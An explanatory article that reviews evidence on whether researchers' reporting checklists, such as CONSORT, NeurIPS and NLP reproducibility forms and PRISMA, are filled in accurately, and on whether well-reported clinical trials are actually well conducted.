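The study was very small, with only six trials that allowed a comparison. One match in six is compatible with a true share of matching papers anywhere from below 1% to 64% (the 95% confidence interval). The standard was also strict, because a paper failed if a single answer was only partly right, even if the information was just in a different part of the paper from the one the author had given. Authors enter page numbers for the submitted manuscript and do not update them after revision and typesetting, so some mismatches may have been trivial. However, the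 investigators used published papers, and peer review usually adds information, so the submitted manuscripts were probably no more complete.

### Larger comparisons

Later studies checked more forms, and more of the items on them. Two concern medical imaging. *Self-reporting with checklists in artificial intelligence research on medical imaging* (2024) examined papers that cite CLAIM (the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging). *Self-reported checklists and quality scoring tools in radiomics* examined a random sample of papers from radiomics, in which researchers use computers to extract measurements from medical images. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* (Kousholt, Præstegaard and colleagues, 2023) examined animal studies with at least one author at a Danish university.

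| Study | Papers examined | Papers with a completed form | Result of checking the forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanco and colleagues, 2018 | 12 | 12, six of them the wrong version | One paper of six matched on all six items |
| *Self-reporting with checklists* | 118 | 12 | 81% of answers confirmed on average (57% to 93% per paper) |
| *Self-reported checklists* | 117 | 7 | Median of 81% of answers confirmed |
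| Kousholt and colleagues, papers from 2018 | 250 | 3 | Mismatches found, but not counted |

In the imaging studies, the checkers could not confirm almost one in five of the answers. This is compatible with the CONSORT result, although it sounds milder. If each answer has an 81% chance of being right, independently of the others, only 28% of papers will have all six answers right, which would be one or two papers in a sample of six.

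Authors in general may fill in checklists less accurately than those in the imaging samples. Only 10% of the papers citing CLAIM came with a completed form, while another 59% mentioned some kind of adherence without proof. Authors who attach a form when most don't are probably more careful than average. The two imaging samples may also overlap, so the second may not independently confirm the first. Some radiomics authors had scored the quality of their own studies, and the checkers' scores were 7.2 lower on average, so these errors tended to favour the authors.

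The Danish study provides little evidence about forms because it found so few. Eighteen of the 250 papers from 2018 included a statement of compliance with ARRIVE, and none came close to full compliance. Three papers included a form: a complete ARRIVE checklist, a list of only its methods items, and a journal's own form. Kousholt and colleagues found that important information, such as the animals' health status and welfare assessments, was either missing or marked "not relevant". Three forms are far too few to establish their conclusion that submitting a checklist will not improve full compliance.

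### Checklists at machine learning conferences

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences. NeurIPS, one of the most prominent, made a reproducibility checklist compulsory in 2019, modelled partly on the Nature journals' form. Its organisers describe the results in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020). Authors answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each item and could add a comment. The items covered what a reader would need to repeat the work, such as a clear model description and error bars showing how much a result varies.

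The organisers could check one answer against reviewers' reports. About 40% of authors said that they had provided their code with the submission, and at least one reviewer reported receiving code for 71.5% of these submissions. No reviewer did so for the other 28.5%, though some may have overlooked it. NeurIPS also expected code only with the final version, so some authors may have answered yes because they intended to supply it by then. Pineau and colleagues list the accuracy of authors' answers as an open question.

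Some authors may also have chosen "not applicable" because it was more comfortable than answering "no". In 89% of submissions, authors said they had described how they ran their experiments, but in 36% they marked error bars as not applicable. At least a quarter of all submissions must therefore have contained experiments to which, by the authors' account, error bars did not apply. This is true of some experiments, but probably not of that many.

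NeurIPS later moved the checklist into the paper and asked authors to justify each answer in a sentence or two. The organisers tell authors that "yes" is generally preferable to "no", but that "no" is acceptable with a proper justification, for example that the extra runs needed for error bars would have taken too much compute. Authors still have some reason to prefer "yes", but readers can now check the justification.

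Conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, introduced a similar form in 2020. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 anonymous forms from four of these conferences. Each form had 17 or 18 items. Authors had to answer the items but did not have to include the information in their paper. Reviewers could see the answers, but the conferences did not publish them.

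Authors answered yes 62.7% of the time, and the conferences accepted papers with more yes answers more often. Magnusson and colleagues grouped the papers by number of yes answers, and that number explained about half of the variation in acceptance between the groups. It is a much weaker predictor for any single paper. On average, the conferences accepted papers with a yes on a given item at a rate only 0.9 percentage points above the overall 39.4%, and papers with a no at a rate 0.7 points below it.

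The trend broke down for authors who had marked every item yes:

| Conference | Forms with every item marked yes | Acceptance compared with the conference's overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020 | 134 (4.5%) | 9.9 points lower |
| EMNLP 2021 | 238 (7.3%) | 6.7 points lower |
| NAACL 2021 | 79 (6.4%) | 3.3 points lower |
| ACL 2021 | 213 (7.3%) | 8.2 points lower |

Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors marked everything "yes" to get past the form. To catch careless answers, the conferences had included an item on whether the paper clearly described its model or method, to which almost every author should be able to answer "yes". This item can expose authors who mark everything "no" or "not applicable", but not those who mark everything "yes".

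The lower acceptance may also be partly due to data collection. One item applied only to papers that had collected new data, so an author who truthfully answered yes to every item must have collected some. The conferences accepted papers with new data less often anyway, by 5.1 points. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since papers with so many yes answers should otherwise have been accepted more often than average.

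NAACL also allowed authors to leave items blank, and 7.2% of them left the whole form blank. The share of all-yes forms was still about the same as at the other conferences, though one might expect it to be lower if those forms came mainly from people looking for a quick way through.

At two of the conferences, reviewers also rated how reproducible each paper seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 0.04 above the mean for yes answers and 0.04 below it for no answers. The gap between yes and no was largest for the item on code, at 0.30. Papers with new data received slightly lower ratings, even when their authors said they had described how they collected it. These ratings are not an independent test of the answers, because the reviewers could see the form and gave only an impression, without necessarily trying to reproduce anything.

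### Why authors tick the box

Misunderstanding is the explanation with the most direct evidence. An author who wanted to deceive readers would probably not direct them to a sentence about picking cards, since a stock phrase about sealed envelopes would have looked much better. In another of the CONSORT mismatches, a nurse "randomly opened a preformed envelope". The authors apparently used "randomly" in its everyday sense and thought this explained how they had generated the sequence.

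Interviews and surveys also make honest error a plausible explanation for wrong answers, though they do not establish the reason for any particular one. *What influences whether researchers adhere to healthcare reporting guidelines successfully?* (Harwood, Albury and colleagues, 2026) combined 18 qualitative studies of researchers' experiences with guidelines. It found that researchers may think they understand the guidance when they do not, and that some use the checklist without ever reading the full explanation of its items. Hopewell and colleagues suggest that authors in the trial of customised checklists may have believed that their papers already complied.

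Some checklist items are worded in ways that can lead to mistakes. The 2010 version of CONSORT included the item "If done, who was blinded", and researchers who ran a trial without blinding could reasonably think they had nothing to report. Readers would then not know whether the trial was unblinded or the researchers had forgotten to report the blinding. Blanco and colleagues recommended deleting "if done", and the 2025 version of the item asks only who was blinded. The item on code at the NLP conferences caused a similar problem. Comments on the forms show that among authors who planned to release their code after acceptance, some answered yes, some no and others not applicable. *Explanation and Elaboration with Examples for CLEAR (CLEAR-E3)*, guidance on a radiomics checklist, recommends using "not applicable" only for items that contain the words "if applicable", and answering all others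 with yes or no.

Authors also usually first see the checklist when they have finished the paper and want to submit it. The team behind the *GoodReports* website compared 20 manuscripts before and after their authors completed one of its checklists. Reporting of methods improved in only five manuscripts, by 11 items in total, although well over a third of the 312 methods items were still missing, some of which may not have applied. The authors may have marked these gaps honestly, so the figures do not show how many boxes they ticked wrongly. But they suggest that many authors treat the checklist as a declaration about a finished paper rather than a prompt to revise it. By the time the paper is finished, the missing information may no longer exist. Harwood and colleagues found that being unable to report an item can leave researchers uncertain or worried.

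Authors also face few consequences for a false yes. In the trial at *PLOS ONE*, for instance, nobody compared the forms with the manuscripts. Magnusson and colleagues recommend publishing the answers to make authors more accountable, but the journals in the 2018 CONSORT study already published them, and the mismatches still occurred. Publishing the forms may still help if readers check them. No study here tested whether a penalty would make the answers more accurate.

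It is harder to say how many false answers are deliberate. The individual mismatches look like errors. The all-yes forms look more like haste or indifference, where an author just wants to reach the next page, without believing the answers or meaning to mislead anyone. Those forms made up only about 6% of the total, so even if all of them were careless, they could not account for an error rate like the one in the imaging studies. Some authors surely tick boxes they know to be false, but none of these comparisons can identify them, because the NLP forms were anonymous and Blanco and colleagues inferred the authors' reasons from their texts.

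Blanco and colleagues also suggest that a completed form may falsely reassure editors and reviewers. There is little evidence that it sways their decisions. *Reported use of reporting guidelines among JNCI* (Botos, 2018) examined 2,209 cancer-journal submissions whose authors had stated whether they used a reporting guideline. About half said yes, and editors were no more likely to accept their papers. Reviewers, who could not see this answer, rated adherence at 3.1 on average when authors claimed to have used a guideline and 2.9 when they did not. Even this small difference is hard to interpret, because the scale counted "not applicable" as zero and placed "fair" below "poor". At the NLP conferences, papers that answered yes to every checklist item were accepted less often, which also suggests that reviewers were judging the paper and not the form.

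A completed checklist could still discourage editors from looking for gaps, even if it doesn't make them more likely to accept a paper. The mismatches in the CONSORT study survived the editorial process, but they would also have survived if nobody had read the checklists. Editors at *BMJ Open* occasionally sent trials out for review without noticing that the compulsory checklist was missing, which looks more like inattention than false reassurance. *A survey exploring biomedical editors' perceptions of editorial interventions to improve adherence to reporting guidelines* found that editors generally favoured having trained professionals check papers, and did not think ordinary peer reviewers should have to do it.

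## Whether a well-reported trial is a well-conducted trial

An independent rater can confirm that a paper covers nearly every item on the CONSORT checklist, but that may not show how well the investigators ran the trial. To find out how closely reporting and conduct are related, researchers have to measure them separately and take their information about conduct from a source other than the paper, such as the protocol or the trial's staff. Few have done so. Most have judged both from the same paper, which may make them look more closely related than they are.

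### Sixty placebo-controlled trials

Huwiler-Müntener, Jüni and colleagues (2002), in *Quality of reporting of randomized trials as a measure of methodologic quality*, examined 60 reports of placebo-controlled trials published in English-language journals between 1985 and 1997. They scored each report on a 25-item scale based on the original CONSORT statement and grouped the trials into low, intermediate and high scores. They used allocation concealment, appropriate blinding and intention-to-treat analysis as indicators of methodological quality.

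| Reporting score | Trials | Adequate concealment | Adequate blinding | Intention-to-treat analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (3.5 to 10.5) | 23 | 1 at most | 16 (70%) | 9 (39%) |
| High (16.5 to 22) | 18 | 8 (44%) | 16 (89%) | 13 (72%) |

Trials with high scores did better on all three indicators. In the group with high scores, 13 trials had an intention-to-treat analysis and 5 did not, which gives odds of 2.6. In the group with low scores, 9 had one and 14 did not, which gives odds of 0.64. The first figure is about four times the second, though with so few trials the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from roughly 1.1 to 15.

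Of the 41 trials in the table, 22 used intention-to-treat analysis and 19 apparently did not, so a reader who doesn't know a trial's score can be 54% confident that it used this analysis. High scores were 2.25 times as common among the trials that used it (13 of 22, or 59%) as among the others (5 of 19, or 26%). Learning that a trial scored high therefore raises the reader's confidence to 72% (13 of 18), and learning that it scored low reduces it to 39% (9 of 23).

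That pattern almost disappears when the trials are grouped by type of analysis and their reporting scores are compared. The median reporting score was 15.0 for the 33 trials with an intention-to-treat analysis and 14.5 for the 14 with an on-treatment analysis, which counts participants according to the treatment they actually took. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about two times in three (P = .67).

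Both results come from the same 60 trials, but the second comparison includes only 47 of them. In the other 13, the type of analysis was presumably unclear. The first comparison counts those trials as lacking an intention-to-treat analysis, and the second leaves them out. Authors who don't explain their analysis probably leave out other things too, so most of the 13 are likely to have had low scores. In the next table, the figures for intention-to-treat analysis are real (the one for intermediate scores follows by subtraction), while the split between on-treatment and unclear is invented to fit the published totals:

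| Reporting score | Intention-to-treat | On-treatment | Unclear | Intention-to-treat, share of all trials | Share of clear trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 4 | 10 | 39% | 69% |
| Intermediate | 11 | 6 | 2 | 58% | 65% |
| High | 13 | 4 | 1 | 72% | 76% |

The steady rise from 39% to 72% almost disappears when the unclear trials are excluded. Neither column shows what the investigators in those trials did. If all of them had analysed by intention to treat, the rate would be higher among trials with low scores (19 of 23, or 83%) than among those with high scores (14 of 18, or 78%). If none had, the original gap would remain.

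The problem is worse for allocation concealment, which was unclear in 22 of the 23 papers with low scores, so the comparison shows hardly anything about how those investigators assigned patients. Even among the 18 papers with high scores, 10 did not show adequate concealment. Huwiler-Müntener and colleagues concluded that similar reporting can hide important differences in trial quality, that investigators may report a well-conducted trial badly, and that readers should distinguish how well a trial was reported from how well it was conducted.

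### Papers compared with protocols

Checking a source other than the paper avoids this difficulty. Soares, Daniels and colleagues (2004), in *Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials*, did this for the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group, a publicly funded network of American and Canadian cancer researchers. They took all 56 phase III trials (large trials that compare a new treatment with the existing one) that the group had completed and published since 1968, and compared the 58 resulting papers with the trial protocols. The group's statistical office then verified what the investigators had done.

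| Feature | Reported in the paper | Actually done |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate allocation concealment | 24 (41%) | 58 (100%) |
| Sample size calculation | 9 (16%) | 44 (76%) |
| Intention-to-treat analysis | 40 (69%) | 48 (83%) |
| Account of drop-outs | 53 (91%) | 53 (91%) |

All the trials had used central randomisation, but only 24 of the 58 papers mentioned it (rounded to 42% in the abstract). A reader who took the omission as a sign of poor concealment would have been wrong about all 34 of the other papers.

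The sample contained no badly concealed trials, so it could hardly show whether failing to report concealment is a warning sign. That would require checking whether badly concealed trials omit the item more often than well-concealed ones. The figures for intention-to-treat analysis do allow such a comparison, and they suggest that omission can be a warning sign. Eighteen papers did not report this analysis. The statistical office confirmed that eight of those trials had done it, and the other ten evidently had not. The analysis was therefore done in 44% of the trials that did not report it, compared with 83% of all trials in the group. Omitting the sample size calculation meant little. Of the 49 papers without one, 35 (71%) came from trials that had made the calculation, compared with 76% overall.

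The figures in the last column also depend partly on the group's own account. Two authors worked in the statistical office that verified the data, and a protocol describes what investigators planned, which they may not always have done. But central randomisation is hard to misremember, so the result on concealment is probably sound.

This finding may not apply elsewhere. The group's protocols went through six phases of development and review, including one by the US National Cancer Institute, before a trial could begin. Soares and colleagues wrote that their sample was select and might not be representative. A few weeks later, in a letter to the *BMJ* titled *Quality of randomised controlled trials*, Handoll (2004) called the study a useful reminder of the difference between reporting and methods, but argued that "an established, motivated, and informed group" was likely to run good trials.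 According to the letter's subtitle, the quality of trial methods is not good in all disciplines.

A Danish study gives a better idea of ordinary trials. *Comparison of descriptions of allocation concealment in trial protocols* (Pildal, Chan and colleagues, 2005) covered all 102 published randomised trials outside dentistry whose protocols the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994 and 1995. By strict criteria, the published papers left allocation concealment unclear in 96 trials. The protocols showed adequate concealment in 15 of these 96 (16%) and inadequate concealment in one. In the other 80, the protocols were also unclear.

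Strict criteria explain part of the contrast with the cancer trials. Seventeen of the Danish trials used central randomisation, but none counted as adequately concealed, because none described how the investigators hid the sequence from the central office's staff. Soares and colleagues counted central randomisation as adequate without requiring that description. Pildal and colleagues also applied a looser standard that accepted "sealed envelopes" with no further detail. Under that standard, 83 papers were unclear. Protocols showed adequate concealment for 33 of them (40%), but most were still unclear.

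Neither an unclear protocol nor an unclear paper proves that allocation was poorly concealed. Pildal and colleagues say their finding fits the idea that unclear reporting often reflects inadequate safeguards, but does not prove it. They add that some protocols may have left out procedures that the investigators followed. Published papers did omit such details. Twenty-six protocols provided for numbered, coded drug containers, which are a good method of concealment, but only three of the resulting papers mentioned them.

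Other researchers asked the investigators directly. Pildal and colleagues compare their results with three such surveys and with the cancer trials. Together these give widely varying estimates of how often investigators properly concealed the allocation when their paper was unclear about it.

| Study | Where the information on conduct came from | Unclear papers | Of these, adequately concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
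| Soares and colleagues | Protocols and trial office | 34 | 100% |
| Devereaux and colleagues | Telephone interviews | 56 | 96% |
| Hill and colleagues | Questionnaire | 32 | 78% |
| Pildal and colleagues, loose criteria | Protocols | 83 | 40% |
| Liberati and colleagues | Telephone interviews | 47 | 23% |
| Pildal and colleagues, strict criteria | Protocols | 96 | 16% |

The surveys with high figures deserve some suspicion. Devereaux and colleagues told investigators about the interview in advance, and took their trials from journals with higher impact factors than those in the Danish sample. They argued that people who would admit to a lack of blinding would also be honest about concealment. Pildal and colleagues answer that blinding is sometimes impossible but poor concealment has no excuse, so investigators may be less willing to admit to it. They also cite two surveys in which researchers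 asked investigators whether they had measured outcomes that they never published. In one, 42 of 49 denied it, and in the other 28 of 35 did, although their protocols showed that they had. The 78% from the questionnaire by Hill and colleagues depends on a guess about the fifth of investigators who never replied.

On the other hand, Liberati and colleagues accepted only central randomisation as adequate, so their 23% leaves out trials that used good envelopes or coded containers. The true figure for ordinary trials of that period probably lies between the extremes, but nobody can give it with confidence. What a reader should infer from an omission depends heavily on who ran the trial. If a cancer network with central randomisation doesn't mention concealment, the fault is only in the reporting, but the same omission by an unknown team at a single hospital is a reason to doubt that allocation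 was concealed.

The paper and the protocol conflicted on the method of concealment in only four of the 102 Danish trials. This offers some reassurance that what papers do report is accurate, but not much, because few of these papers described a method at all, and because investigators can depart from a protocol or, in rare cases, make up what they report.

### Reported quality, actual quality and the size of the effect

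Earlier research linked unclear or inadequate concealment to larger treatment effects, and Pildal and colleagues put the average exaggeration in that research at 20% to 30%. *Compelling evidence from meta epidemiological studies*, a later survey of such research, describes the effect as probably modest. It finds larger exaggeration when patients know which treatment they are getting and report their own outcomes.

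Most such research classifies trials by their published descriptions, so the "unclear or inadequate" group must include some trials with good concealment. Pildal and colleagues drew a testable conclusion from this. If poor concealment inflates results, the well-concealed trials lower the group's average exaggeration, and results from the badly concealed trials must be more exaggerated than that average. For example, if 40% of the group concealed allocation properly and showed no exaggeration, an average of 20% across the whole group would require about 33% in the rest. Sorting trials by their actual methods should therefore make the association stronger.

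Mhaskar, Djulbegovic and colleagues (2012), in *Published methodological quality of randomized controlled trials*, extended an earlier study of the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group's trials to eight cancer groups sponsored by the National Cancer Institute. They compared papers with protocols for all 429 phase III trials the groups had published up to 2006. As in the earlier study, the papers described the methods poorly, but the protocols showed that the methods were good. Trials with poorly reported allocation concealment exaggerated the effect of treatment by an average of 6%, and those with poorly reported blinding by 24%. When the investigators classified the trials by actual quality instead, they found no association between quality and effect size.

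Mhaskar, Magazin and colleagues describe their method in a separate abstract on the same trials, *Impact of reported vs. actual methodological quality assessment on treatment effect size*. They counted a safeguard as actually present if either the protocol or the paper described it. They measured treatment effect with the hazard ratio for overall survival, which compares the rate of death in the two treatment groups, and compared the average hazard ratios of poorly and well reported trials. Based on the result, they warn that reviewers who judge the risk of bias from published papers can reach misleading conclusions about how much flawed methods distort results.

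Their finding suggests that poor reporting can go with larger effects for reasons other than poor methods. Perhaps teams that write careless papers also differ in some other way, such as the treatments they study. But the finding is weak evidence that concealment does not matter. If nearly all of the 429 trials had good concealment, as all 56 did in the earlier study, then too few had poor concealment to reveal an exaggerated effect, and the analysis would probably find no association even if concealment matters.

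The two positive results are also hard to interpret. The ratio of hazard ratios is 0.94 for concealment (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.99) and 1.24 for blinding (1.05 to 1.43). A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and these lie on opposite sides of it, yet both abstracts describe exaggerated effects. Unless the two ratios compare the trials in opposite directions, one of them should mean that poorly reported trials found smaller effects. The size of the blinding ratio is surprising in any case, because knowing which drug a patient received can do little to change whether a researcher records the patient as dead.

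### Adherence and risk of bias

A more common approach is to score a sample of papers for both adherence and risk of bias, then check whether the scores agree. *Completeness of reporting is suboptimal* (2022) did this for 200 randomised trials published between 2011 and 2020 in 68 rehabilitation journals. One reviewer scored adherence to CONSORT, and two others independently judged risk of bias with a standard tool from Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of health research.

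On average, the papers adhered to 65% of the checklist. Trials at high risk of bias scored 5.5 percentage points lower than trials at low risk, with a confidence interval from −10.9 to 0.0, so the difference is barely distinguishable from zero. It amounts to between one and two items on a 25-item list, which is too small a gap for a reader to sort good trials from bad ones. By comparison, registered trials scored 10.2 points higher than unregistered ones, and papers in the top quarter of journals scored 11.7 points higher than those in the bottom quarter. As with journal endorsement, experienced teams may explain part of the pattern, since they probably write fuller papers and make fewer mistakes.

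*The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials* (Vinkers, Lamberink and colleagues, 2021) is a far larger study and looks at trends over time. It used RobotReviewer, software trained on human ratings, to estimate risk of bias from the full text of every trial report the team could obtain. It also searched each report for the word CONSORT.

| Share of trial reports | 1990–95 | 2010–18 |
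|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias from poor allocation concealment | 62.8% | 50.9% |
| Risk of bias from a non-random sequence | 54.0% | 36.4% |
| Risk of bias from unblinded outcome assessment | 56.6% | 51.8% |
| Mention CONSORT | 1.1% | 19.5% |

Risk of bias was also lower in journals with an impact factor above 10, where mentions of CONSORT were more common. Vinkers and colleagues suggest that better knowledge, compulsory registration and stricter reporting requirements may explain the improvement, but they don't claim to have shown this, and many other things changed in medical research over those decades. They also point out that a paper that mentions CONSORT may not have followed it. The search could even pick up the ordinary word "consort". The software's judgments of concealment matched those of human reviewers about 71% of the time, which is too inaccurate for judging a single trial but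 less of a problem for a trend over thousands.

### Why the two scores are bound to agree

A deeper problem with both studies is that the person or software judging risk of bias usually works from the same paper that supplies the adherence score. Innocenti, Giagio and colleagues acknowledge in the protocol for the rehabilitation study, *Adherence to the CONSORT statement and risk of bias assessment*, that appraising a trial's methods is "highly dependent on what is reported within research reports".

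A paper that never mentions allocation concealment loses a point for adherence. The trial also can't be rated as low risk of bias, because the reviewer has no description of concealment to judge. The older Cochrane tool rates such cases "unclear", and the newer one usually leads to "some concerns". Because the same omission worsens both scores, adherence and apparent quality will correlate across a few hundred papers whatever the investigators did. In the cancer trials, a reviewer with only the 58 papers would have found 24 trials with adequate concealment and 34 without, and all 34 would have had incomplete reports. Reporting would have matched apparent quality perfectly, although all the trials had concealed their allocation in the same way.

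Many studies then merge the unclear trials with the bad ones. The software in the Vinkers study gives only two ratings, "low" and "high or unclear". *What is the influence of randomisation sequence generation and allocation concealment*, the analysis of physical therapy trials, classed concealment as inappropriate in 348 of 393 trials. In 282 of those (81%), the method was unclear or missing from the paper, and only the other 66 papers described an inadequate method.

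Current reviews still face the problem. *Adjunctive Use of Platelet‐Rich Plasma With Fractional CO2 Laser*, a review of treatments for acne scars, rated all seven of its trials "some concerns" for randomisation because their reports did not describe it sufficiently. *Dietary Supplements and Oxidative Stress Management in Young Adults Following Intensive Exercise* treats missing descriptions more carefully. Half of its studies did not describe concealment and another 30% described it only partly. The review explains that these omissions prevent a confident judgement and leave selection bias possible, but do not confirm that concealment was inadequate.

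There are good reasons to count an omission against a trial. *The effect of the CONSORT statement* (Rademaker, Ramakers and colleagues, 2020) notes that authors who omit something may deserve the benefit of the doubt, or may have left it out strategically. If reviewers always gave the benefit of the doubt, authors with something to hide would do best to leave it out. Counting omissions against a trial suits a doctor who has to decide whether to trust a result, but it may lead reviewers to discard good trials, a concern raised in a commentary published with the Soares study. It also makes the ratings poorly suited to testing whether well-reported trials are well conducted, because the ratings already depend partly on how well the trials were reported.

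Dechartres, Trinquart and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of poor reporting and inadequate methods over time*, deal with this better by keeping the categories apart. They collected the risk-of-bias ratings of 20,920 trials from Cochrane reviews, and treated "unclear" as a sign of poor reporting and "high" as a sign of inadequate methods. For allocation concealment, the ratings changed as follows (the share at low risk follows by subtraction):

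| Rating for allocation concealment | Trials from 1986–90 | Trials from 2011–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 20.1% | 49.0% |
| Unclear | 70.1% | 44.6% |
| High risk | 9.8% | 6.4% |
| High risk, as a share of trials with a clear rating | 32.7% | 11.6% |

The share of trials at low risk of bias rose by 28.9 percentage points. Nearly nine-tenths of that rise (25.5 points) came from a fall in unclear ratings, and only 3.4 points came from a fall in high-risk ratings. Most of the rise therefore shows only that papers had become clearer. Someone who merged the unclear and high-risk trials would see their combined share drop from 80% to 51% and might mistake clearer reporting for much better trials.

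The last row of the table leaves out the unclear trials, but it can still show an improvement when conduct hasn't changed, because authors choose what to describe. Those who alternated patients between treatments have more reason to leave out their method than those who used a central telephone service. For example, 60 of every 100 trials could have concealed allocation properly in both periods. If authors in the first period described the method in 20 of those 60 trials and 10 of the other 40, a third of the clear reports would show inadequate methods. If authors in the second period described it in 49 of the 60 and 6 of the 40, the share would fall to 11%. These figures almost match the real ones, yet they involve no change in how investigators ran their trials. Conduct probably did improve somewhat over 25 years, but the ratings alone cannot show by how much.

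Reviewers sometimes write to the investigators for missing details, so they don't have to rely on the report alone. Dechartres and colleagues mention this as one reason reviews differ. When two reviews had rated the same trial, their ratings of allocation concealment agreed 75% of the time, and most disagreements in the ratings were over whether the risk of bias was low or unclear.

### Whether reporting rules improve later trials

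A checklist might raise the quality of research over time even if it is a poor guide to the quality of any one study. The CONSORT group hoped for this indirect benefit, and Soares and colleagues thought it was reasonable to expect because the list highlights many elements of a good trial. This can happen only if investigators know the list while they are still planning the trial, care how their answers to it will look, and have the resources to use the better method.

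Trends in published trials are the main evidence, and they are mixed. Like Dechartres and colleagues, Catillon (2019), in *Trends and predictors of biomedical research quality, 1990–2015*, used ratings from Cochrane reviews, so her sample of 20,571 trials probably overlaps with theirs. She classed a trial's methods as adequate if the trial was at low risk of bias from all six sources she considered, and as inadequate if it was at high risk from at least one. She classed the rest, which had an unclear risk from at least one source but a high risk from none, as poorly reported.

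| Classification of the whole trial | 1990 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate methods | 2.6% | 10.3% |
| Inadequate methods | 54.9% | 59.5% |
| Poorly reported | 42.5% | 30.2% |

The share of poorly reported trials fell by 12.3 points, while the share with adequate methods rose by 7.7 points and the share with inadequate methods rose by 4.6. If planning for the checklist had greatly improved the conduct of trials, the share with known flaws should have fallen. Clearer papers seem to have revealed flaws as well as strengths, which helps readers but is not the benefit the CONSORT group had in mind.

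This result is less discouraging than it looks. One high-risk rating is enough to put a trial in the inadequate class, and inadequate methods became more common for only one source of bias, the blinding of participants and staff. Dechartres and colleagues and Vinkers and colleagues also found that blinding got worse. Vinkers and colleagues suggest that investigators may be running more trials of non-drug treatments and more trials in ordinary care, where blinding is often impractical even for a team that knows the checklist well. The safeguards that seem to have improved most are allocation concealment and proper random sequences, which any team can use. This is roughly what we would expect if reporting rules encouraged investigators to use the safeguards that were easy to adopt, but cheap computers and central randomisation services could have produced the same pattern without any checklist.

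The timing doesn't help much in choosing between these explanations. Rademaker and colleagues divided 989 trials from recent Cochrane reviews into periods based on the publication dates of CONSORT's versions, and examined how often reviewers had rated an item as unclear. Compared with trials from 1995 or earlier, the odds of an unclear rating showed no significant overall change in 1996–2000 or 2001–09, but were about 31% lower from 2010. Descriptions of the random sequence improved earlier, in the 2001–09 period. A delayed response to CONSORT is plausible, because a trial can take years from planning to publication, but the delay makes it impossible to separate CONSORT's effect from that of everything else that changed meanwhile. Catillon adds that reviewers may have found more information about recent trials in registries and protocols, so some of the apparent improvement in reporting may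 come from better access to these other sources. All these ratings primarily measure how clearly a trial was reported, and they measure its conduct only where the paper is clear.

Good conduct can come from reviewing a trial before it starts. The Radiation Therapy Oncology Group ran high-quality trials before CONSORT existed, according to Soares and colleagues. It rigorously reviewed every protocol before the first patient enrolled, when reviewers could still change the design. Pildal and colleagues similarly recommend that committees approving and funding research require protocols to describe adequate concealment, and that the public be able to read those protocols. Trial registration also happens early if investigators follow the rules. Catillon found adequate methods in 15.8% of registered trials, compared with 5.7% of the whole sample, though this may be because careful teams are more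 likely to register.

SPIRIT, the guideline for trial protocols, applies the checklist at this earlier stage. According to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, investigators should describe the planned concealment in enough detail for someone to judge whether it is adequate. An investigator who cannot fill in that item still has time to arrange concealment before the trial starts, for example by buying opaque envelopes. *A quality analysis of clinical anaesthesia study protocols* rated 126 protocols from the Chinese trial registry and found that 111 (88%) were of low quality, meaning that more than half of the SPIRIT items were missing. The study also offers a small, early test of whether the guideline changed practice. Of the 18 protocols registered after SPIRIT appeared, 16 (89%) were of low quality, practically the same share as before. But the study only included protocols registered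 up to April 2015, about two years after the guideline came out, and many of the investigators may never have heard of it. The ratings also covered only what the protocols described.

A convincing test would randomise research teams at the planning stage, tell half that they must report a list of safeguards, and then use records such as allocation logs to check what each team did. None of the studies described here did this. The closest experiments, at *PLOS ONE* and *BMJ Open*, began at manuscript submission, after the animals and patients had been assigned to their groups.

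## PRISMA and the quality of systematic reviews

Doctors and the committees that write treatment guidelines often rely on systematic reviews instead of single trials. A systematic review uses an explicit method to gather all the studies on a question, judge how far each one can be trusted, and combine their results. PRISMA is the reporting checklist for these reviews, roughly equivalent to CONSORT for trials, and here too a complete report may describe poor work. Methodologists have built separate instruments for judging how well a review was carried out, and several teams have scored the same reviews with both a reporting checklist and one of these instruments.

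### The steps of a review

Reviewers start with a question that names a population, a treatment, a comparison and an outcome, such as whether exercise classes prevent more falls among people over 65 than usual care does. They decide in advance which studies will be eligible, then search databases of published papers, trial registers and other sources for studies that might qualify. Two people, ideally working independently, read the titles and abstracts and then the full text of the promising papers. The reviewers extract the data from the studies they keep and judge each study's risk of bias. Finally, they combine the results, often in a meta-analysis, an average that gives more weight to more precise studies.

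*The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021), published in March 2021, is the current reporting guideline. It contains 27 items in seven sections and a flow diagram that tracks papers from the search to the final selection. It replaced the 2009 version, which more than 60,000 reports had cited. The new version is stricter in places. Authors should now present the full search strategy for all databases, rather than for at least one. They should also cite studies that appear to qualify but were left out, and explain why.

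Page and colleagues state that PRISMA 2020 is not a guide to conducting reviews and advise against using it to assess their methodological quality. They refer readers to other tools for that, including AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS.

*AMSTAR 2* (Shea, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) is a set of 16 questions for assessing a review of health treatments. Shea and colleagues regard seven areas as critical: a protocol registered in advance, an adequate search, justification for excluding studies, assessment of risk of bias, suitable methods of meta-analysis, attention to bias when interpreting the results, and a check for publication bias (studies with favourable results are published more often). One critical flaw reduces confidence in the review to "low". Two or more reduce it to "critically low", which means that readers should not rely on the review. A review with no critical flaw rates "high" if it has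 at most one minor weakness and "moderate" if it has more. Shea and colleagues advise against adding up the answers, because a good total can hide a critical flaw.

Whiting, Savović and colleagues (2016) designed ROBIS for a narrower purpose, to judge whether the way reviewers worked could have distorted their conclusions. Assessors answer questions in four areas, rate their concern about each as low, high or unclear, and then judge the whole review. A review of badly flawed trials can still have a low risk of bias if the reviewers took those flaws into account.

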